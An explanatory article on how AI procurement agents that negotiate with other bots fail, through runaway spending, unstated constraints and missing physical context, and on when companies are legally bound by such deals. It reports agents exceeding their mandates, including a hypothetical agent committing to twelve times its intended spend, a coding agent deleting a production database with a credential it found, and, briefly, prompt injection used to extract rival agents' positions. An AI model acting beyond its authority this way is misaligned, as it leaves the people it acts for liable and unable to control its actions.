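# How autonomous procurement agents fail when they negotiate with other bots: runaway spending, unstated constraints and missing physical context

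## How does an autonomous procurement agent buy something?

Procurement is the process of buying goods and services for an organisation, which includes deciding what to buy, finding suppliers, agreeing terms, placing orders and paying for what arrives. Software has handled parts of this process for decades, but a procurement agent is an AI system that can search for suppliers, negotiate and place orders without a person approving each step. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. The seller may also have an agent, and the AI system that negotiates for the other party is called a counterpart agent.

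### From request to invoice

Most business purchases follow the same steps, whether a person or software carries them out. For example, a hypothetical catering company uses 200 cases of disposable gloves a year, and its stock is running low.

A purchase begins with a request. In a company without agents, a kitchen manager fills in a form with the item, the quantity and perhaps a budget, and a buyer who knows the kitchens reads it. With an agent, the manager types an instruction such as "buy 200 cases of gloves at no more than $50 each." The agent has to turn that sentence into a specification, and it either guesses the details the manager left out or leaves them blank. *AWS Marketplace lets AI agents buy software autonomously* (Shao, 2026) describes this step at Amazon Web Services' online software store, where buyers now explain what they want to build and an agent expands the short prompt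 into a long list of requirements.

The agent next looks for suppliers by searching catalogues and the web, reading the results and keeping a shortlist. Human buyers usually screen candidates before anyone talks about price. Maersk, the Danish shipping company, turns its business units' needs into scores and invites only suppliers that meet a minimum, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Procurement in the Age of Automation*, a study of dozens of organisations. An agent can also check paperwork. Adam Markowitz, whose company Drata sells compliance software, told Shao that a security review of one software vendor can involve 50 to 60 requirements, and that an agent checks the vendor's documents against each of them and quotes the passage behind its conclusion.

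The agent writes a request for quotation to each shortlisted supplier, and the suppliers answer with a price, a quantity, a delivery date and conditions. The agent then compares the replies. A fair comparison would use landed cost, the full cost of having goods where the buyer needs them, including freight, duty, storage and waste, but many quotations give only a price per case.

The agent then negotiates if there is something to gain. Each side has a reservation price, which is the highest price the buyer will pay or the lowest the seller will accept. If the buyer's is higher than the seller's, any price between the two leaves both sides better off than no deal, and they bargain over which price to settle on. The caterer's instruction sets its reservation price at $50 per case but doesn't limit total spending. It also doesn't cover side terms, which are all the terms of a deal other than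 the price and quantity of the first order, such as a minimum purchase, a renewal, or a delivery or liability clause.

The buyer then issues a purchase order, which sets out the goods, the price and the delivery address. An agent does this with a software call, which is no harder for it than a web search. By this point at the latest, the organisation has made a commitment, which is an obligation the other party can enforce even if no money has changed hands. Whether an agent's order has this effect is a separate legal question. The organisation's exposure is the total it could owe under all the commitments its agent has made.

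When the goods reach the loading bay, someone counts the cartons and finds shelf space for them, but the agent has only the records that people and scanners enter. Finally, the seller sends an invoice, and the accounts department compares it with the purchase order and the delivery record before paying. This three-way match catches a bill for goods that never came, but not an order that the company should never have placed, because the documents still match.

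Vendors now sell automation for nearly all of these steps. *AI Is Automating the Job Procurement Was Never Supposed to Have* (Global Supply Chain Council and Lehman, 2026) lists products for several of them, including purchase orders, invoice matching, chasing approvals, supplier paperwork and requests for quotation. Most of this work is clerical and a mistake in it wastes time, but a mistake in negotiating or ordering can leave the company owing money.

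### Inside the agent

A current procurement agent is built around a language model, a program that reads text and writes a continuation. The model cannot order anything on its own, so the software around it supplies tools, which are functions the model calls by writing a request in a fixed format. With these tools, it can search a catalogue, look up stock, send a message or create a purchase order.

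The agent works in a loop. The software gives the model its instructions, a list of tools and a record of everything so far. The model writes a message or a tool request. The software carries out the request and adds the result to the record, which the model uses to choose its next step. In the glove purchase, one turn might be a catalogue search, another a request for a quotation, and another a counter-offer. The loop ends when the model reports that it has finished or when the software stops it. The loop has no built-in pause between accepting an offer and placing the order, so a company that wants one has to add it.

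The record has to fit into the context window, the amount of text a language model can process at one time. Developers measure it in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* lists one million tokens for several of the company's 2026 models. It equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages, so a million would be about 2,500 pages. The model's output also takes up room, including the reasoning it writes before it answers, according to Anthropic's developer documentation. A supply contract for gloves still fits many times over, so the size of the window is rarely a problem for a single purchase.

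A worse problem is information that the agent never receives. Vladimir Keil, chief executive of Lio, a start-up that sells procurement agents, estimates that about 80% of the real work of purchasing happens outside a company's system of record. In *a16z对话：企业级软件都将被AI Agent重做一遍*, 鲍 recounts Keil's example of an $8,000 aluminium purchase. The system shows the amount but not the 30 meetings, 500 emails and 20 spreadsheets that may lie behind it. The 80% is an estimate from a vendor selling the remedy, but the problem would remain even at half that figure.

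The agent's instructions usually combine standing rules with the current order. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) describes the prompt as serving as the agent's mandate, a recorded statement of what it may buy and within what limits. If a limit is set in the ordering software, the software rejects any order that breaks it, whatever the model writes. But if the limit is only in the prompt, the model weighs it along with everything else in its context window, including the seller's messages.

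### Scripted negotiators and language-model agents

Some of what is called AI negotiation is older and narrower than this. In an electronic auction, suppliers bid against one another under the buyer's rules. MIT Sloan Management Review reports that Walmart has run auctions with up to 150 suppliers and several rounds in about two hours. The same study describes chatbots that bargain with small suppliers. Managers first choose which suppliers the bot will approach and which trade-offs it may offer, such as earlier payment in return for a discount. The bot then presents these options to a person at the supplier. Its outcomes are "deterministic", in the study's word, and surprises are impossible. ASCM's *AI Powers Procurement at Walmart* also mentions precise limits on what the retailer's bot may concede.

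A bot of this type can agree to a three-year contract only if someone has included three-year contracts among its options. A language-model agent writes its own offers and reads free text, so it can respond to proposals that nobody foresaw. This flexibility is much of its commercial appeal, but it can also let terms that nobody approved into a deal.

The seller's side of the negotiation has been changing as well. A salesperson who receives a strange order may call to ask whether the buyer meant it. Tim Baarslag studies automated negotiation at CWI, the Dutch national research institute for mathematics and computer science. Commenting on the Walmart bot when it was new, he said in CWI's *Negotiating with a robot* that the field had not yet reached its ultimate goal of two bots closing a deal by themselves. Researchers have since staged such bargaining on a large scale, including Liang and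 Xu's 9,840 negotiations between language models. Public accounts of two companies' agents negotiating real contracts are much harder to find. Keelvar, which sells sourcing software, expects structured data to replace chat between bots, a forecast that favors its own products.

### Who uses these agents, and for what

PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (2026) reports that Walmart, Maersk and the telecoms group Vodafone all run AI negotiators at scale and that the resulting terms are binding. But the companies involve people at different stages. Revilla and Saenz, who have studied such projects for more than six years, describe the differences in *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* (2025). Walmart's system negotiates replenishment terms for frequently bought, low-margin items without human approval. At Maersk, a human expert approves the final agreement.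 For maintenance and operations contracts, Vodafone has used a semi-autonomous system, in which software can adjust prices within set limits and people make the critical decisions.

*How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations*, by Van Hoek, DeWitt (a Walmart vice president) and colleagues, reports that Walmart automated because it has more than 100,000 suppliers. About 20% of them had signed standard terms, often without negotiation, because hiring more buyers would have cost more than it gained. Purchasing departments call these small accounts the tail. The early deals covered things like office supplies and shopping carts rather than goods for resale. It is hard to establish from outside how far the present system is a language-model agent. Liang and Xu call it one, but they cite a product page from Pactum, the company that supplies the system.

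Many of the large figures in this field are claims by a vendor, Pactum. Its *Enterprise procurement, already autonomous* reports that more than 50 companies have put $55 billion of spending through its software, and that the manufacturer Honeywell has run over 2,500 autonomous negotiations. The $55 billion does not show how much the software settled without a person, and Pactum adds that the customer's own staff set the limits and approvals. Its largest autonomous deal was worth just over $28 million and saved $750,000, according to company figures in Estonian World's *Estonian-American AI startup Pactum raises USD20 million*. Bloomberg Government's *Pactum Lands $20 Million in Maersk-Backed Funding* (2024) reports that Maersk has used Pactum for spot trucking since 2021 and helped to finance the company in 2024, so Maersk is not a disinterested source either.

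AWS went further in November 2026, when it let customers of its marketplace give an agent a budget and decide which purchases go to a person. Matt Yanchyshyn, the AWS vice president in charge, told Shao that the agent may buy on its own in categories where a company is comfortable with that. The buyer is responsible for setting the guardrails. An executive at Vanta, an AWS partner, expected full autonomy for small, frequent purchases and a person involved in deals of seven figures or more. According to Keil, Lio's customers have people approve every round at first, then raise the agent's authority from thousands of dollars to hundreds of thousands.

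Surveys appear to disagree about how common autonomous procurement agents are. *Scaling Agentic AI in Tech Procurement* (2026), a survey of more than 200 technology buyers by the consultancy BCG, found that most enterprises are piloting or using such systems. Gartner (2026), a research firm, reports that only a small minority of procurement departments are actively pursuing them. Much of the gap probably comes from different definitions. BCG studied six uses, which include finding vendors and analysing contracts but not negotiating or ordering, and a clear majority of its companies keep a human in control. *Most Procurement AI Investments Are Stalling* (Jain, 2026) covers negotiation directly. Of 240 senior procurement leaders, 82% were open to agents negotiating purchases for them, and 6% already had agents doing so. Zycus, a software vendor, paid for that survey, though a figure as low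 as 6% does little to promote the market it sells to.

### The glove order, and three ways to fail

Gloves are the sort of small, repetitive purchase that companies hand over to agents first. A caterer tells its agent to buy 200 cases at no more than $50 each, which implies a bill of at most $10,000. The seller's bot offers $40 a case if the caterer buys 1,000 cases a year for three years, and the agent accepts.

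The $40 price is a fifth below the $50 limit, but the agent has committed to spending 3 × 1,000 × $40, or $120,000, twelve times what the manager had in mind. The 3,000 cases would last the caterer 15 years at its rate of use. The agent departed from the instruction by treating 200 cases as a need to cover and not as a maximum. Yet a report that multiplies the $10 gap between limit and price by the number of cases would show a saving of $30,000.

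The order contains three failures, which can also occur separately. Runaway spending means that an agent commits more money than its principal meant to spend, whether in one large deal or through many small ones that each look reasonable. In the glove order, the excess is the difference between $10,000 and $120,000.

An unstated constraint is a limit the principal would insist on but never told the agent about. The caterer would not commit to any glove supplier for three years, but nobody thought to write that down. An agent can break such a constraint without overspending, for example by buying exactly 200 cases at $45 from a firm that the owner is in a legal dispute with.

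Physical context means the facts about places, equipment, goods and transport that determine whether a buyer can receive and use a purchase. The agent had no record of how many cases fit in the storeroom or how long gloves last in storage. Without this context, an order can fail even if the price, quantity and contract are correct, for example because the lorry cannot reach the door.

A company could end up with 3,000 cases of gloves even if nobody cheated. In this example, the seller's bot made an open offer, and the agent's software worked as its makers intended. Fraud by outsiders is a separate problem. It includes forged invoices, stolen passwords and prompt injection, in which someone plants text that overrides an agent's instructions. According to PYMNTS, one entry in a negotiation contest used prompt injection to make rival agents reveal their private positions.

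The agent's computing bill is also separate from the money it spends on purchases. For Claude Fable 5.1, a model from September 2026, Anthropic charges $10 per million tokens of input and $50 per million tokens of output, so a negotiation with a million tokens in and 100,000 out costs $15. Input accumulates because the model rereads the record at every turn, and an agent stuck in its loop can waste a significant amount of money. But the caterer owes that money to the model's provider, so a cap on computing would not limit the $120,000 it has promised the glove seller.

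## When is an organisation bound by a deal its agent made?

The caterer owes nothing for the extra gloves unless the seller could enforce the deal in court. Judges would decide that using a few short statutes about software and contract rules much older than computers. If both companies are American, US law matters most, but a Singapore judgment and a United Nations model law deal more fully with the difficult questions.

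### Offer, acceptance and intention

A contract usually starts with an offer, a proposal definite enough that the other side can close the deal by agreeing to it. Acceptance is agreement to the terms offered. A reply that changes something important normally counts as a counter-offer, although US sales law has special rules for conflicting standard terms. Each side must also give or promise something, in this case gloves and money.

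The parties must also intend to make a binding agreement, but courts infer intention from what each side wrote and did. A buyer who signs an order while secretly planning to ignore it has still made a contract, because the seller can only go by what it sees.

This approach made it fairly easy for courts to accept contracts made by machines. In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (Singapore Court of Appeal, 2020), the judges recalled an English case about a car park. The owner of a ticket machine makes an offer by having it ready to take money, and the customer accepts by paying, even though nobody at the company knows about the customer. The judges also drew on a 2007 English ruling about insurance software that calculated quotes and issued policies after brokers typed in a customer's details, using criteria the insurers had set. The English court held the insurers to policies they did not yet know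 about because they had chosen to sell insurance that way.

Those insurers had at least approved the criteria in advance. Nobody at the catering company had ever considered a three-year contract for gloves.

### Contracts that no person reviewed

The main US text is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a template for state laws that a national commission completed in 1999. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Section 14 lets the electronic agents of two parties form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" their actions or the resulting terms. Massachusetts has enacted this wording in *Automated transactions; contracts*. An electronic agent is a program used to start or answer a transaction without a person reviewing each action, so a procurement agent fits the definition well.

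According to the drafters' official comment, if no person was thinking about the deal, the intention behind it comes from the programming and use of the machine. Under section 9 of the Act, an electronic record is attributable to a person if it was that person's act, and the acts of a person's software count. One of the drafters' examples is a computer that issues a purchase order in response to stock levels, which is close to what the caterer set up.

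The drafters mostly had preset programs in mind, but they foresaw software that might act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and expected courts to adapt the definition if such software arrived. The caterer could argue that a language model goes beyond its user's programming when it agrees to terms of its own choosing. Section 14 gives this argument little support, because it does not require anyone to have foreseen the terms.

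But section 14 removes only the objection that no human reviewed the deal. Ordinary contract law still decides whether the messages amount to an offer and an acceptance, and on what terms. US law also generally requires a written record for larger sales of goods, which can be electronic. In the drafters' examples, two emails agreeing on a sale of widgets fail this requirement because neither gives a quantity, while emails for 100 widgets at $1,000 satisfy it. The glove messages specify 1,000 cases a year for three years, so the caterer can't use this requirement to avoid the deal.

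Federal law has a matching rule in the *Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce Act* (US Congress, 2000), usually called E-SIGN. A court may not refuse to enforce a contract solely because electronic agents helped to form it, so long as each agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". E-SIGN excludes much of US commercial law but covers sales of goods, including gloves. FindLaw's *The New Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce Act*, an early legal commentary, warned that people who send bots to act for them may face "enormous, unintended liability".

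The UN's trade law commission, UNCITRAL (2024), also addresses this question in its Model Law on Automated Contracting, which has no force until a country enacts it. The Model Law expressly covers non-deterministic systems, such as language models, whose output can vary even when the input is the same. Under Article 7, an automated action is attributed to a person by whatever procedure the parties have agreed. If they have agreed none, it is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose, even if the outcome was unexpected. UNCITRAL's guide to the law suggests considering who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited from the action. In the glove order, the first two factors point to the caterer, and so does the third if the low price counts as a benefit.

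A careful buyer could use the agreed procedure. For example, the caterer and its suppliers could agree in advance that an order counts as the caterer's only if it carries a code from the finance department. The caterer could then disown an order without the code much more easily.

### Authority, and the limit the seller never saw

When a human employee makes a deal, the law of agency determines whether it binds the employer. Actual authority is the power the employer has given the employee, expressly or by implication. Apparent authority exists when the employer's own words or conduct lead an outsider to reasonably believe that the employee has the power to make the deal.

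Suppose the caterer employs a purchasing manager and privately tells her to spend no more than $10,000 on gloves. If she signs for $120,000, she has exceeded her actual authority. But the caterer gave her the title and let her deal with suppliers, so a seller who didn't know about the limit might reasonably believe she could sign. In that case the caterer has to honour the contract, and any complaint it has is against her.

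Software doesn't fit this scheme, because a legal agent is a person who agrees to act for someone else and owes them duties, and a program can do neither. The Uniform Act's drafters describe even an "electronic agent" as a tool whose user is generally responsible for the results. UNCITRAL also takes the view that automated systems have no independent will or legal personality. It leaves agency law in place for the people involved with the software, such as a purchasing service that runs it on the caterer's behalf.

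If a court treats purchasing software as a tool and attributes its acts to the company using it, the company can be worse off than if an employee had disobeyed instructions. A seller with good reason to doubt a purchasing manager's authority cannot use apparent authority to hold the company to the deal. Courts apply no equivalent test when they attribute the software's act to its user, so the seller's doubts matter only under the rules on mistake or unexpected actions. Courts might borrow the idea of apparent authority, since much the same reasons for it apply to software.

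Under either approach, a budget limit that the seller doesn't know about is unlikely to undo the deal. The caterer gave its instruction to buy 200 cases only to its own software. It would have a much stronger case if it had told the seller beforehand that any order above $10,000 needs the finance director's signature. A signed payment mandate could help prove what the caterer had authorised, but it would not show that the seller knew about the limit.

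*Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) distinguishes between an agent's instructions and its access. Its example is a coding agent at PocketOS, a small software company, which deleted the company's production database in about nine seconds. Written rules forbade the deletion, but the agent had found a credential that allowed it. The caterer similarly put a limit in its agent's prompt, which suppliers never see, but gave the agent the power to place any order.

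### Disowning the software

Air Canada tried a more direct defence. Jake Moffatt booked a flight in November 2022 after a grandmother's death, and the airline's website chatbot suggested that customers could apply for a bereavement fare afterwards. Staff later refused the refund because the airline's policy did not allow retroactive applications. Law360 Canada's *Court rejects Air Canada’s ‘remarkable’ denial of liability* reports that Moffatt claimed $880.

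In *Moffatt v Air Canada*, the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, understood the airline to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It called this "a remarkable submission" and held the company responsible for everything on its website, whether on a fixed page or from a chatbot (quoted in Sookman, 2024). Mondaq's *It was my chatbot not me* reports a total award of $812.02.

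The case is a weaker precedent than its fame suggests. A small-claims ruling of this kind does not bind other courts. Lenczner Slaght (2024), a Canadian law firm, notes that an employee represented the airline and that neither side appears to have offered evidence about how the chatbot worked or who had programmed it. The claim was for negligent misrepresentation (carelessly giving false information that someone relies on to their loss), so the tribunal did not have to decide whether a chatbot can make a contract. In the glove order, the ruling is more relevant to the seller than to the caterer. If the seller's bot had assured the caterer's agent that it could cancel at any time, the seller would struggle to blame the bot, though the caterer would still have to show that it relied on the assurance.

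US regulators have taken a similar position. At a Reuters event on 25 September 2026, Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), objected to "this anthropomorphizing of these tools". He argued that when a tool carries out its user's instruction, people do not treat the tool as the problem. In *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, Zweifel-Keegan expects companies to need detailed logs of who authorised a task and with what permissions and limits. But Ferguson was describing how he would enforce existing law, and Brinsa points out that no rule, statute or court ruling yet supports the remarks. The FTC polices unfair and deceptive conduct and does not settle contract disputes between a caterer and a glove supplier. It would mostly influence such a case indirectly, because logs kept for a regulator can also become evidence in a private lawsuit.

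Intention causes less trouble in contract law than in other areas of law, because contract law judges it from outward conduct. For example, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate hearing that hacking statutes fit autonomous agents badly because the statutes require a person to gain access intentionally.

### When both sides' software makes a mistake

The caterer might accept that the order was its own act but still ask a court to set the contract aside for mistake. Quoine, from Singapore, is the leading case on this defence for contracts made between machines.

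Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 was a trading firm that used it. In April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but failed to update the program that fetched prices from other exchanges, which left its own exchange short of normal orders. Quoine's software flagged two customers as people who might not be able to repay their loans, and automatically closed their positions at the best price available, which was B2C2's. B2C2's director, Maxime Boonen, had programmed a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, another cryptocurrency, for times when the exchange had too few orders. The market rate was about 0.04. In 13 trades, B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether, which would normally have fetched about 12 bitcoin.

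Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. A majority of the Singapore Court of Appeal held that Quoine had broken its contract with B2C2. Two parts of the reasoning matter for procurement.

The majority first asked whether the mistake concerned a term of the contract, such as the price, as the common law requires. According to Asia Law Network's summary, the two customers had instead made a wrong assumption about how the exchange worked. The judges cited an English case in which one company settled a shipping claim after its employee got a date wrong, and the other side's employee noticed but kept quiet. The settlement stood because the date was only a reason for agreeing to it, not one of its terms.

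The other part concerned knowledge. The party seeking to escape the contract must show that the other side knew of the mistake, but no human on either side knew about these trades when they happened. The judges therefore looked to the programmer's state of mind, from the time of programming until the contract was made. They asked whether Boonen had known, or should have known, that only someone acting under a mistake would ever accept his offer, and whether he was trying to take advantage of that. They decided against Quoine. They also refused to imagine the traders meeting face to face and noticing the strange price, because that would have given the parties "another last look" when they had chosen to trade without a right to review each deal.

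The glove deal would probably fail this test. The caterer's agent had the price, quantity and duration right. The caterer's mistake was about its own software, which it believed would stop at 200 cases. If a price 250 times the market rate did not get the losing traders out of their deals, a bulk discount is unlikely to get the caterer out of this one.

US law gives the caterer a better chance of getting out of the deal. Under the general contract principles that the Uniform Act's drafters cite, a party can escape a contract because of a mistake about a basic assumption if the other side had reason to know of the mistake and the mistaken party does not bear the risk of it. The seller would reply that a company takes that risk when it lets software place orders unsupervised.

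Quoine is also difficult to apply to language models because it concerned deterministic programs, which always produce the same output from the same input. The judges could work back from the trade to what Boonen had meant his program to do. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* asks whose state of mind counts when the party that made no mistake uses non-deterministic AI and no person was involved in making the contract. The developer of the seller's language model knew nothing about gloves, and nobody at the seller wrote the offer of 1,000 cases a year. The best evidence may be the seller's prompt. An instruction to suggest bulk discounts is ordinary salesmanship, but an instruction to push large quantities on other companies' bots because they rarely refuse would look like a plan to exploit mistakes. UNCITRAL considered a general rule on state of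 mind for automated systems but left the question to judges.

### Rules for errors and surprises

Section 10 of the Uniform Act sounds more promising for the caterer. It covers changes and errors in electronic records that occur "in a transmission between parties". In one of the drafters' examples, a buyer orders 100 widgets but the buyer's computer system changes the number to 1,000.

The section's strongest protection is for individuals who make an error while dealing with another party's electronic agent. They can avoid the effect of the error if the agent gave them no chance to prevent or correct it. To do so, they must promptly tell the other side about the error, follow reasonable instructions about returning the goods, and not have used or benefited from them. The parties cannot waive this protection by agreement. It might cover a kitchen manager who typed 1,000 instead of 200 into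 the seller's ordering bot, if a court applied it to someone buying for a company.

The rule does not cover deals between two bots. The drafters' comment treats an error by an electronic agent as a system error, which falls under the other parts of the section. Under one of these, if the parties agreed on a security procedure for catching errors and only one side followed it, that side can get out of the deal if the other would have found the error by following it too. If the parties had no such procedure, the general law of mistake applies. The caterer and the seller had none, and it is doubtful whether section 10 covers the glove order at all, because the seller received exactly the acceptance that the caterer's agent sent.

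Article 8 of the UN Model Law, on unexpected actions by automated systems, is the closest fit. Under it, the other party may not rely on an action if the party whose system acted could not reasonably have expected it, and the other party knew, or should have known, that the action was unexpected. UNCITRAL explains that this could defeat the whole contract or only particular terms, so a court might remove the three-year commitment and leave a smaller purchase in place.

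The caterer would struggle to meet either condition. The first depends on what a company in its position could reasonably have expected, so its own surprise is not enough. The more widely people know that language models exceed their instructions, the harder it is to call such an order unforeseeable. To meet the second, the caterer would have to point to something the seller saw, such as an original request for 200 cases. Countries that adopt the Model Law can also leave out Article 8, and the parties can agree to exclude it, which a seller might do through its standard terms.

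### Consumers have more protection than businesses

Much of the law that lets people out of bad purchases applies only to consumers. In the European Union, a consumer can usually withdraw from an online purchase within 14 days without giving a reason. Under E-SIGN, a consumer must give informed consent before electronic records can replace legally required paper disclosures, but businesses have no similar right. In 2025, the European Law Institute, which drafts proposals for legal reform, adopted model rules for digital assistants that make consumer contracts.

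Even consumers can lose this protection when their own software does the buying. In Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?*, Aaron Painter, chief executive of the identity company Nametag, says that banks treat a purchase as the customer's responsibility once the customer has authorised an AI to act. According to the article, American Express is the only credit card provider that covers incorrect purchases by AI.

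A business buyer usually has to negotiate its own protection. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) proposes standard clauses for this purpose, but the May 2026 text was a working draft that the European Law Institute had not yet approved. Such clauses only help if the other company accepts them, and a small caterer has little power to insist.

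The caterer might also bring a claim against the company that supplied its agent. The UN Model Law does not cover such claims, so they depend on the contract with the supplier, and software contracts often cap the supplier's liability. PYMNTS's *When AI Agents Break the Rules, Who Pays?* (2026) describes a hypothetical buying agent that agrees with other buyers' agents on a maximum price. The company using it could face an antitrust investigation and a separate dispute with its AI supplier over who should have prevented the agreement.

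### The caterer against the glove seller

The seller has a simple case. Its bot offered 1,000 cases a year for three years at $40, and the caterer's agent accepted. Section 14 makes the lack of human review irrelevant, and section 9 treats the acceptance as the caterer's own. The seller knew of no limit, and the price was below what the caterer had been willing to pay. The seller can also argue that it would be unfair to let buyers cancel whatever their agents bought by mistake, because every automated purchase would then give them a free option to keep the contract if glove prices rose and cancel it, claiming a mistake, if prices fell.

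The caterer's best argument is that the seller had reason to know of the mistake, which would help the caterer under US law and under article 8. If the caterer's agent first asked for 200 cases, the seller then received an acceptance for 15 times that quantity, with a three-year commitment that the request never mentioned. A human salesperson might well have called to check. On this view, the seller saved money by taking that person out of the process and shouldn't be better off because nobody was there to notice.

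On the facts given, the seller probably wins. Customers often accept volume discounts, and the seller could not tell from a request for 200 cases that the buyer would refuse 3,000. The result could change if the seller had received notice of a spending limit, or if its records showed that it knew the caterer used only 200 cases a year. The caterer should also compare its purchase order with the seller's confirmation. If the order was for 200 cases and only the confirmation mentioned three years, the caterer may never have accepted the larger deal, in which case it would not need to prove a mistake.

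If the contract stands, the caterer will look for a right to cancel. Quoine thought it had one because it had warned in a risk statement on its website that it might cancel trades at an "aberrant value". But under its user agreement, filled orders were irreversible, and the Singapore Court of Appeal found no term that allowed the cancellation. Likewise, a purchasing policy on the caterer's website would probably not help unless it was part of the contract.

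Even without a right to cancel, the caterer can refuse the gloves and pay damages, which may be far less than the $120,000 price. In US sales law, the usual measure is the contract price minus the market price, plus the seller's extra costs and minus any expenses it saves. If the market price is $37 a case, the difference on 3,000 cases is $9,000. A seller with more gloves than customers can argue that it has lost a sale and claim its profit instead, which would be $24,000 at $8 a case. A seller can generally demand the full price only for goods that the buyer has accepted or that the seller cannot reasonably resell.

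A take-or-pay clause could raise the bill back to $120,000, because it requires the buyer to pay for the minimum quantity even if it doesn't take delivery. If the first 1,000 cases arrive and the kitchens start using them before anyone reads the contract, the caterer will probably owe $40,000 for that delivery, and a court may also treat its silence as approval of the whole deal.

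## How do agents come to overspend, in one deal and across many?

The glove contract committed the caterer to twelve times what its manager had in mind, even though each case cost less than the manager's limit. An agent can also overspend by paying more for one item than its principal allowed. Researchers found that the better models seldom did this in simulated bargaining. Larger sums are at risk when an agent places many orders that each pass their own check but nobody checks the total.

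### Breaking a budget in a single deal

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had language model agents bargain over one product at a time. They collected 100 real products (cars, electronic devices and real estate) with their retail prices, and asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to estimate the seller's wholesale cost for each. One was a Toyota Camry with a retail price of $26,995 and an estimated wholesale cost of $21,596. Both agents saw the retail price and a description of the product. Only the seller's agent saw the wholesale cost, and only the buyer's agent saw the buyer's budget.

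For the main tests, the researchers drew 50 products at random and ran each with five different budgets. For the Camry, these would be:

- $32,394, which is 20% above retail
- $26,995, the retail price
- $24,295.50, halfway between retail and wholesale
- $21,596, the wholesale cost
- $17,276.80, which is 20% below wholesale

No price can satisfy both sides at the lowest budget, so the buyer should walk away. Each of nine models played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself, for a total of 81 pairings and, if every pairing ran in full, 20,250 negotiations.

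The buyer's agent opened the conversation, and the two sides took turns for up to 30 rounds. After each round, GPT-4o extracted the seller's latest price and judged whether the buyer had accepted it, rejected it or was still negotiating. The buyer's instructions included the line "Do not exceed this budget under any circumstances" and restated the rule twice in other words.

Zhu and colleagues counted two kinds of bad purchase. Their out-of-budget rate is the share of all attempted negotiations that closed above the buyer's budget. Their overpayment rate is the share of completed deals that closed above the retail price. A buyer with a budget of $32,394 who pays $30,000 for the Camry overpays by $3,005 but stays within budget. A buyer with a budget of $24,295.50 who pays $25,000 goes over budget, even though the price is almost $2,000 below retail.

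All the violations happened at the three budgets below the full retail price, which make up three-fifths of the negotiations. The last column of this table therefore multiplies the published rate by 5/3 to show how often each buyer went over budget in those negotiations.

| Buyer's model | Closed above budget, all negotiations | Closed above budget, three tighter budgets only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.36% | 0.6% |
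| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.53% | 0.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.69% | 2.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.18% | 3.6% |
| o3 | 2.73% | 4.6% |
| o4-mini | 2.98% | 5.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.78% | 8.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.25% | 10.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.76% | 19.6% |

The adjustment may also explain why Zhu and colleagues write that both GPT-3.5 and Qwen2.5-7B broke the budget in more than 10% of all cases. For GPT-3.5, that is true only without the two generous budgets. Even the adjusted rates understate the risk per purchase, because they count negotiations that ended without a deal. If 100 negotiations produce 40 deals and four of those are over budget, the out-of-budget rate is 4%, but 10% of purchases are over budget.

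Most of the stronger models kept to the budget in the great majority of cases, but OpenAI's o3, the best negotiator in the study, broke its budget more than seven times as often as GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model. Across six of the models, Zhu and colleagues found a correlation of −0.67 between negotiating skill and a combined index of errors, a moderate relationship based on very few data points.

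Sellers' agents made the opposite mistake and sold below cost. Qwen2.5-7B did so in 7.91% of its negotiations overall, and in almost 18.5% when the buyer had the lowest budget.

### Why the buyer pays too much

Zhu and colleagues attribute the budget violations to unstable decisions, weak arithmetic and imperfect instruction-following, but they did not test these causes separately. The wording of the task probably contributes too, because the agent is "tasked with purchasing a product" and told to aim at completing the transaction. If the seller will not accept a price within the budget, the agent can obey the limit only by buying nothing. Violations became more serious as budgets shrank, as one would expect if agents sometimes put closing a deal ahead of staying within budget.

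The same difficulty with walking away also led some of the weaker buyers, most of all Qwen2.5-7B, to keep asking for a lower price after the seller had named its minimum, until the 30 rounds ran out. This wastes computing and time, but it doesn't commit the buyer to anything.

*The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), gives the example of a buyer who wanted to spend $500 on an iPhone that usually sold for $1,000. The agent bought it for $900. The study measures bargaining success by the price reduction rate, which is the discount as a share of the retail price. By that measure the agent won a 10% discount, even though it exceeded the user's budget by $400. Jiaxin Pei, a co-author of the study, told Stanford HAI that he would not trust an AI to negotiate his next car purchase.

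Overpayment had a different cause and mostly happened when the buyer had a high budget. In the conversations the researchers sampled, the seller's agent asked early on how much the buyer could spend, and the buyer's agent told it. The seller then made offers close to that figure, even when the figure was above the list price, and the buyer accepted without objecting. GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5 and both Qwen models overpaid to some degree, while the DeepSeek models, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini did not.

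A budget is a buyer's reservation price, and a human negotiator knows to keep it private. A language model writes its messages from the same text that contains its budget, so only its instructions and training keep the figure out of a reply. Zhu and colleagues describe a prompt that told buyers not to reveal the budget unless necessary, but the full prompt in their appendix has no such line and only forbids revealing "internal thoughts or strategy". Some of the disclosure may therefore have happened because the instructions didn't clearly forbid it.

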